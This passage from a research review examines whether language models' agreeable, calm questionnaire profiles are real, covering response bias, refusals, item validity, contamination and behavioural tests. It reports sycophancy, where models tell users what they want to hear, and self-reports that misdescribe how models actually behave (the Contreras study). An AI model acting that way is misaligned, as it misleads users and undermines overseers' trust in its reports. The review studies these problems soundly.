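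The BFI-44 results in PsychoBench are also too extreme for bias alone to explain. A respondent who ignores the content of the items has a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of at most 2 points in either direction. On the BFI-44, such a respondent can't score above 3.22 on agreeableness or below 2.50 on neuroticism. All five models in PsychoBench scored at least 3.8 on agreeableness, and four scored below 2.5 on neuroticism, so the models' answers must have depended on what the items said.

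The IPIP-NEO questionnaires are more vulnerable because most of their agreeableness items are reverse-keyed and most of their neuroticism items are forward-keyed. A habit of disagreeing with items therefore raises agreeableness scores and lowers neuroticism scores. The effect is small on the 300-item version, but on Johnson's 120-item version a bias of −1 shifts each score by 0.42 points in the desirable direction. Johnson's view that such habits matter little in people fits the low human bias in Meyer and colleagues' data, but the less balanced keying could create part of the profile in language models.

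On the BFI-44, a tendency to agree with items can distort openness more than any other trait, because only two of its ten items are reverse-keyed. A bias of +1 point per item raises the openness score by 0.6 points, more than the average gap between the PsychoBench models and people. The evidence for high openness was already weak, and this bias leaves it weaker than the evidence for agreeableness or calmness.

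### A bias share says nothing about the average

Meyer and colleagues' analysis of variance concerns how models differ from one another, so it doesn't show that the agreeable and calm answers most models share are an illusion. The paper's title could suggest that they are, because it calls the profiles "largely a measurement artifact".

Bias could explain all the variation in agreeableness scores between models without explaining why the scores are high. If every model had an agreeableness trait of exactly 4.3 and biases ranged from −0.7 to +0.7, bias would explain 100 percent of the variation, yet every model would still describe itself as kinder than most people do.

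As Meyer and colleagues point out, the trait estimate would also include social desirability rather than separating it out as bias, because a respondent who wants to look good answers forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items just as a kind respondent would. Their results are evidence against acquiescence being the main source of differences between models, but they don't show whether the models' shared self-description is accurate, imitated or flattering.

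Another result from the same study does challenge the usual profile. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale, whereas very agreeable and calm respondents should have scored well above it on agreeableness and well below it on neuroticism.

### Why the trait estimates are near the midpoint

Part of the clustering follows from the limits of the scale. F and R both have to lie between 1 and 5, and for both to do so,

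distance of the trait from 3 + size of the bias ≤ 2

A model with a bias of 1.5 points can't have a trait estimate above 3.5. The model whose bias index was 0.99 almost always chose the same end of the scale, so its trait estimates would have to be close to 3. A model therefore can't have both a strong bias and a strong profile, and a sample with many strongly biased models will have many trait estimates near the middle of the scale. This also means that trait and bias are not fully independent, although the calculation of the shares assumes they are.

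The choice of models matters for the same reason. The researchers aimed to include nearly every open chat-tuned model on a large public site that met their criteria and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Half of the models had no more than 7.5 billion. Since each model counts as one respondent, a small model that few people use affects the average as much as GPT-5.4 does. If the 46 open models averaged 3.3 on the agreeableness trait and the ten proprietary ones averaged 4.2, the overall average would be 3.46. The profile would then look weak even though the most widely used models had a strong one.

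PsychoBench fits this explanation, because Llama 2 7B, the smallest model whose size is known, was closest to the human sample on agreeableness and neuroticism. But model size can't be the whole explanation. Mainz University's November 2026 press release, *Chatbots with personality?*, describes a study in which seven models rated themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than 70 people did. The seven included the open models Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Orca 2, several of which are small.

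Another likely cause is that each model received one item at a time, which also weakened GPT-4's profile in the study by Salecha and colleagues. But Shao and colleagues also sent each model every item as a separate request, without its earlier answers, and their nine models still mostly scored above people on the desirable traits. Presenting items one at a time may weaken the profile in some models, but it doesn't reliably remove it.

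The two studies also handled refusals differently. Meyer and colleagues told the models to act as respondents and output only a valid answer, and they used software that prevented the open models from outputting anything else. A model that would otherwise have replied that a statement doesn't apply to an AI had to choose a number. If it chose 3, the middle option, its trait estimate moved towards the midpoint but its measured bias did not increase, because the statistical model of responses has no separate term for a preference for that option. Meyer and colleagues list this as a limitation. Shao and colleagues let models answer "N/A" and left those items out of the scores.

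The cleaned data are public, so anyone can test these explanations. Comparing trait estimates for only the ten proprietary models with the human averages on the same items would show whether the midpoint clustering extends to the assistants that most people use. Counting the 3s in each model's answers would show how much of the clustering comes from neutral replies. Until someone reports both, the result is a good reason to doubt that every chat-tuned model has the agreeable, calm profile, but it gives little reason to doubt the high scores found in large commercial models.

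### Unanswered items

Letting models decline items creates its own problems. Shao and colleagues resubmitted an item whenever a model refused, replied "N/A" or gave an unusable answer, and kept the first valid number from up to five attempts. An item that a model declined four times and then rated therefore counts as answered.

For emotional stability, 27.4 percent of the answers were still missing after all five attempts, so at least that share of first replies must have been unusable. If the attempts were independent, the share could have been as high as 77 percent, which would require every item to have the same chance of failing (0.77 to the fifth power is about 0.27). Some of the emotional stability scores may therefore rest on answers that the models gave only after repeated requests.

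Missing answers were also common for extraversion (24.9 percent) and conscientiousness (22.0 percent). The overall figure for the IPIP-50 was 17.8 percent, so agreeableness and openness averaged only about 7 percent. On the other questionnaires, models left fewer than 3.4 percent of answers missing for items about cruelty, dominance or excuses for immoral conduct. They were more willing to answer whether they were cruel, which they denied, than whether they often felt blue.

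Models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. Across all seven questionnaires, DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38 percent of the items unanswered, the two Claude models about 3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 2 percent. Every model declined more often in English than in Chinese. A classifier could identify the model from its pattern of missing answers 67 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing. The missing answers are therefore far from random, and two models' scores on the same trait may be based on different items.

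The researchers calculated each trait score from the remaining valid answers, even if there was only one. Suppose a model scores 4.4 on emotional stability with 27.4 percent of its answers missing. If the missing answers had all been neutral, the score would be 4.0. If they had all been as anxious as possible, it would be 3.5, still above the Open Psychometrics average of 2.93. Missing answers at this average rate could considerably exaggerate a model's calmness, but they could not make an anxious profile look calm. The possible error is larger for models that declined far more often.

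### Items that presuppose a body and a life

The refusals point to a more basic objection, that many items lack content validity for models. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn and colleagues, March 2026) gives "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" as items that can't apply to a language model. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by summarising the words people use to describe one another, and Zierahn and colleagues see little reason why the same five dimensions should summarise a program's behaviour.

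The objection matters for the scores as well as their interpretation, because a literal answer to an item that doesn't apply can raise a model's score on a desirable trait. A model has no belongings, so it can truthfully rate the item about leaving belongings around "Very Inaccurate", but the scoring counts that answer as highly conscientious. If a model denied the eight distress items on the IPIP-50's emotional stability scale because it has no moods, and answered the other two neutrally, it would score 4.6, nearly two human SDs above the Open Psychometrics mean, without having claimed to stay calm.

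Balanced keying reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With five items describing distress and five describing calm, the same answers would give a score of 4.0. In Meyer and colleagues' formulas, half of the departure from the midpoint of 3 would count as trait, giving the 4.0, and the other half would count as a bias of −1, so a perfectly literal respondent would appear both calm and biased.

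Sühr and colleagues call the general requirement measurement invariance, which means that two respondents with the same level of a trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. An orderly person might sometimes leave a coat on a chair and answer 2 to the item about belongings, while an equally orderly model would answer 1. If many items work this way, models and people can score differently on the questionnaire without differing in the trait.

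This could help explain which traits stand out. Shao and colleagues found the largest gaps in conscientiousness and emotional stability, two of the three traits with the most unanswered items. The third was extraversion, on which models score close to the human average. Many extraversion items are about parties and strangers, and a literal denial can lower the score instead of raising it. The pattern is suggestive, but developers also train assistants to be thorough and even-tempered, which would lead to high scores on conscientiousness and emotional stability too.

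The objection applies less to agreeableness. An assistant responds to people, so statements about helping, insulting or taking an interest in others have a fairly clear meaning for it. The low rate of missing answers suggests that the models treated most of these statements as applicable. The content of the statements alone therefore gives more reason to doubt the models' low neuroticism scores than their high agreeableness scores.

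Rewriting unsuitable items, the obvious remedy, doesn't guarantee that the Big Five will describe how models differ. Four of the five traits merged across models even on the inventory that did best in Zierahn and colleagues' content validity check.

Another problem is that models may have seen the items in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether 21 models had learned the items and their scoring, and whether they could produce a requested score. It found that models had memorised widely used inventories such as the BFI-44. A model that has learned which answers count as agreeable can give them consistently, even on a perfectly balanced questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data contain more about personality tests than about risk questionnaires, which may be why the models were less biased on the personality items.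 If so, a lower bias score could partly reflect a model's familiarity with the test.

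## Do models behave as agreeably and calmly as they say?

Questionnaires alone can't show whether models behave as kindly and calmly as their answers imply. Some researchers have therefore tested whether models that score higher on a trait also show more of it in their behaviour. Others have examined behaviour directly, regardless of the models' scores.

### Big Five scores and behavioural tasks

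Besides comparing base and tuned models, Han and colleagues gave 12 chat-tuned models five tasks adapted from psychology experiments. They used earlier research on people to predict how each trait should relate to each task.

| Task | What the model does | Prediction for higher agreeableness | Prediction for higher neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card ends the game | Less risk | Unclear |
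| Stereotyping | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Less bias | More bias |
| Overconfidence | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence | Less overconfident | More overconfident |
| Inconsistency | Rates its confidence in the same answer again | More consistent | Less consistent |
| Sycophancy | Judges a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user who takes the opposite side | Gives way more | Gives way more |

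The researchers ran each task 27 times per model and checked whether the link between each trait score and the behaviour had the predicted direction. It did in 62 percent of cases for agreeableness and 45 percent for neuroticism, and neither figure differed reliably from the 50 percent expected by chance. Across all the traits, including self-regulation, about 24 percent of the links were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those had the predicted direction. The share of significant links in the predicted direction was 75 percent for agreeableness and 30 percent for neuroticism.

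These percentages count a tiny correlation the same as a strong one. By a rough calculation, if a trait correlated with a behaviour at 0.20, samples of 27 runs would show the right direction about 84 percent of the time, while a rate of 62 percent corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06.

The sycophancy results were especially inconsistent. Higher agreeableness scores were associated with giving in less often among the six small models, but more often among the six large ones. Both results were statistically significant, but nearly cancelled out when the researchers combined all 12 models. Lower neuroticism scores were associated with giving in more often overall, the opposite of the prediction.

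Some of the predictions drawn from human research are also weak. Han and colleagues support the link between agreeableness and sycophancy with a 2008 study by Nettle and Liddle, which concerns how well agreeable people understand what others are thinking, not how readily they give in to them. And because the researchers analysed each model separately, they mostly related small changes between runs of one model to small changes in its behaviour. Even a person who scores slightly higher on agreeableness one day than the day before need not behave more agreeably.

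Another possible problem with the first study was that it put the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, several of the same researchers put both in the same conversation for 11 models. Big Five scores still didn't predict behaviour. Only three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait gave statistically significant results, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of the three went against the prediction.

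Questions about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, worked much better. Across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, answers to such questions correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40, close to the correlation of about 0.47 between people's intentions and their behaviour. Correlations between people's broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20.

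Much of this agreement may come from the model seeing its earlier answers. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between the model's answers and its sycophancy largely disappeared. Sycophantic behaviour was also inconsistent between conversations, so there was little stable behaviour for a questionnaire to predict. Stereotyping, by contrast, was almost perfectly repeatable.

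### Assistant behaviour rated by people

The Big Five may simply be the wrong traits for describing an assistant. To remove that problem, Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about what assistants do, such as adding background that the user did not request. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, he found that the models' answers formed five dimensions:

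- responsiveness, or adapting to users and engaging with them
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness, or caution and refusal
- boldness, or originality and confidence
- verbosity, or adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help

He then gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five dimensions, giving 906 ratings. Three language models rated the full set, but none rated replies from its own developer's models.

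On average, the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.51.

Unreliable ratings could produce a low correlation even if the self-reports were accurate. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between models rather than chance, such as which rater happened to see which reply. Contreras estimated it by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two halves and comparing them. The highest correlation that two measures can be expected to show is

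highest correlation = √(reliability of self-reports × reliability of ratings)

Dividing the observed correlation by this limit estimates what it would be with perfectly reliable measures.

| Dimension | Self-report and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Highest correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
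| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

If the self-reports had matched behaviour perfectly, the observed correlations would have averaged about 0.65, so imperfect ratings explain little of the gap, except for verbosity. Guardedness is the clearest case because raters agreed most about it. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports put it about 2 SDs below the average model on guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. With only 25 models, each correlation is imprecise, so a true value of about 0.3 on any one dimension is hard to rule out.

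The model judges can't simply replace the human raters. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human raters'. Language models may have learned similar patterns for how a helpful assistant sounds, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate one another. A study that used only model judges could therefore overstate the accuracy of self-reports.

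None of the five dimensions is agreeableness or neuroticism. Responsiveness and deference overlap somewhat with a cooperative manner, but the raters did not judge whether replies were kind, and no dimension resembles anxiety. The study shows that models can describe themselves very consistently and still be ranked wrongly by those descriptions, even on behaviour that outsiders can observe. This is a reason to distrust rankings of models by self-reported agreeableness or neuroticism, but it doesn't show that models are less kind or calm than their scores imply.

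### A tendency that all models share

These correlations reflect differences between models or between runs, so, like Meyer and colleagues' bias shares, they can't rule out a tendency that all models share. Even if every model described itself as very agreeable and behaved more kindly than most people, random differences in the scores could leave them uncorrelated with behaviour.

The models' narrow spread makes even a real link hard to detect. If a trait correlates with a behaviour at r in people, and the relationship is otherwise the same in models, the correlation to expect among models is

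r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the SD between models divided by the SD between people. For the seven models that Bodroža and colleagues tested on the BFI-2, u was 0.50 for agreeableness and 0.29 for neuroticism. A human correlation of 0.20 would then shrink to about 0.10 for agreeableness and 0.06 for neuroticism. Researchers would need nearly 800 independent models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10.

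This argument works less well for Contreras's results. The models' scores for responsiveness ranged from 1.49 to 3.79 on the five-point scale, and the raters saw reliable differences in guardedness, so there were differences that the self-reports could have matched. The argument works better for deference, where every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98. All 25 models denied being deferential, and correlations can't show whether those denials were accurate.

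The argument also provides no evidence that models really are kind and calm. Getting that evidence requires measuring how kindly or calmly they behave, preferably alongside people in the same situations.

### Is sycophancy agreeable?

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of giving an accurate or independent answer. It resembles agreeableness because agreeable people tend to avoid conflict.

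Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether 13 small models agree with users more often when playing more agreeable characters. They had each model play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and rate each character's agreeableness. They then used 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked the model to agree. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, and the correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, more agreeable characters agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.48.

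Han and colleagues found a much weaker effect. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but changed their sycophancy little and inconsistently. Their test required a model to abandon its own earlier judgement, while a character in Shah and colleagues' study only had to endorse an opinion. Shah and colleagues also compared very disagreeable characters with very agreeable ones, whereas Han and colleagues compared an agreeable character with the default assistant, which may already be close to the agreeable end of the range.

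In nine of the 13 models, the default assistant agreed with users more often than the average character did. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36 percent of the time by default and 5 percent on average when playing a character. But the characters' average agreeableness was near the middle of the scale, below the usual human average, so this shows only that the assistants were more compliant than a fairly disagreeable set of characters. A model that agrees with a user may also be giving the answer it would have given without knowing the user's opinion.

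Sycophancy fits only part of human agreeableness. Shah and colleagues measured four facets of the trait: trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The IPIP-NEO also has modesty and morality facets, and the morality facet includes the reverse-keyed item "Use flattery to get ahead", so a person who flatters others to win them over should score lower on agreeableness on the full questionnaire. Someone who cares about a friend may also have to tell them that their business plan will fail. A sycophantic model is therefore agreeable in that it avoids conflict, but less agreeable when it comes to being honest or looking after the user's interests.

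Models avoid the label "sycophantic" when choosing between traits. In *Same Voice, Different Lab* (2026), Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo repeatedly told nine models to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it. Another language model then inferred the chosen trait from each reply. Of 144 traits, "sycophantic" was among the 15 least preferred for all nine models, while systematic, methodical and analytical were among the most preferred.

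This is evidence from replies, rather than questionnaires, that models from different developers share a preference. But the researchers named the traits in the prompt, and a model can avoid "sycophantic" because the word is an insult, much as it would reject an unflattering questionnaire item. The experiment doesn't show how often the models flatter users when nobody mentions the word. In OpenAI's own tests, which Krishna and colleagues cite, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5, so this behaviour can change considerably between releases.

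### How observers rate models

Psychologists often ask people who know a respondent to rate that person's traits, to avoid relying on self-reports. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) applied this method to language models with assigned personalities. Other models talked with them and rated them, and a small group of people rated them from the same conversations. For agreeableness and neuroticism, the observer models' ratings matched the human ratings better than the self-reports did. The self-reports followed the assigned personality more closely. A model can therefore report its assigned personality accurately without showing it clearly enough in conversation for people to notice.

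People's ratings can mislead too, because a pleasant tone seems to improve their impression of a chatbot in general. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read a chat with one of two chatbots, one designed to be agreeable and one not. On a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, they rated the agreeable chatbot much higher on agreeableness (5.00 against 2.38), emotional stability (5.39 against 3.33) and conscientiousness (5.50 against 4.33). They also thought it was more intelligent. An observer may therefore call a friendly assistant calm without having seen it under strain.

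Both studies gave the models personalities to play, so neither shows how people would rate a default assistant compared with a human. The comparison could be fairer if raters did not know whether a person or a model had written each reply.

### Calm under pressure

Neuroticism mostly concerns how someone reacts when things go wrong, and a short, friendly exchange hardly tests that. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which users repeatedly rejected a model's answers. The researchers scored the frustration in each reply and counted a score of 5 or more as high negative emotion. More than 70 percent of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 27B reached that level, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

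Gemma 27B's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a single question would have made it look calm. In the Mainz University study, an older version, Gemma 2, was among the seven models that described themselves as more emotionally stable than people did. The two results concern different versions, but they show why a good questionnaire score can't rule out distress in a long, unpleasant conversation.

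The results for most of the other models support their calm self-descriptions. Seven rejections would irritate many people, but these models almost never expressed strong frustration. However, the researchers had no human comparison group, and they note that some negative emotion may be an appropriate response to such treatment.

Models can also behave more calmly than they describe themselves. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares questionnaire answers with models' choices in concrete scenarios, with both converted to percentages. The average gap was 22.7 points. The largest, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, a trait related to neuroticism. Models often reported *more* impulsiveness than they showed there, so self-reports on this trait do not always flatter the model. The scenario choices were consistent, since separate halves of the scenarios gave nearly the same profile.

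### Distress in a therapy setting

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026; first posted in December 2025 and later revised) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. On a Big Five questionnaire, all three scored high on agreeableness and comparatively low on neuroticism. Yet when asked general questions about their past and relationships, they described their training in terms of fear, shame and punishment. Claude repeatedly declined to act as a client.

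The researchers later varied how the therapist behaved and gave the models a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. With a warm therapist, 80 percent of sessions produced scores that would count as moderate or severe anxiety in a person. With a therapist who used cognitive therapy, which reframes a client's thoughts, the figure was 96 percent. With a neutral interviewer, no session reached even the mild range, and the average score was 0.04.

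The models may have been playing a role, imitating the many accounts of therapy in their training text. Khadangi and colleagues argue that role-play can't fully explain their answers, because the same themes returned when the researchers started a new conversation for every question, banned words about training, or replaced the therapy session with a performance review.

The subject matter was the main thing that lasted across these changes. A model has little to discuss about its past except its training, and a performance review brings up evaluation and limits. The emotional language depended much more on the setting. When the researchers told the models to refer to themselves in the third person and avoid emotional language, none of the 175 answers expressed shame. The near-zero anxiety scores with a neutral interviewer also fit the role-play explanation better than they fit a lasting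 state of distress.

The anxiety scores are still self-descriptions, so they don't show that the models would act anxiously in other work. The same objection applies to the calm answers, because the patient, even-tempered assistant is also a role that developers trained the models to play. Models play this role in most of their conversations, so it is probably a better guide to their usual behavior than the role of a therapy client. How consistently they keep to it depends on the model and on how hard the conversation becomes.
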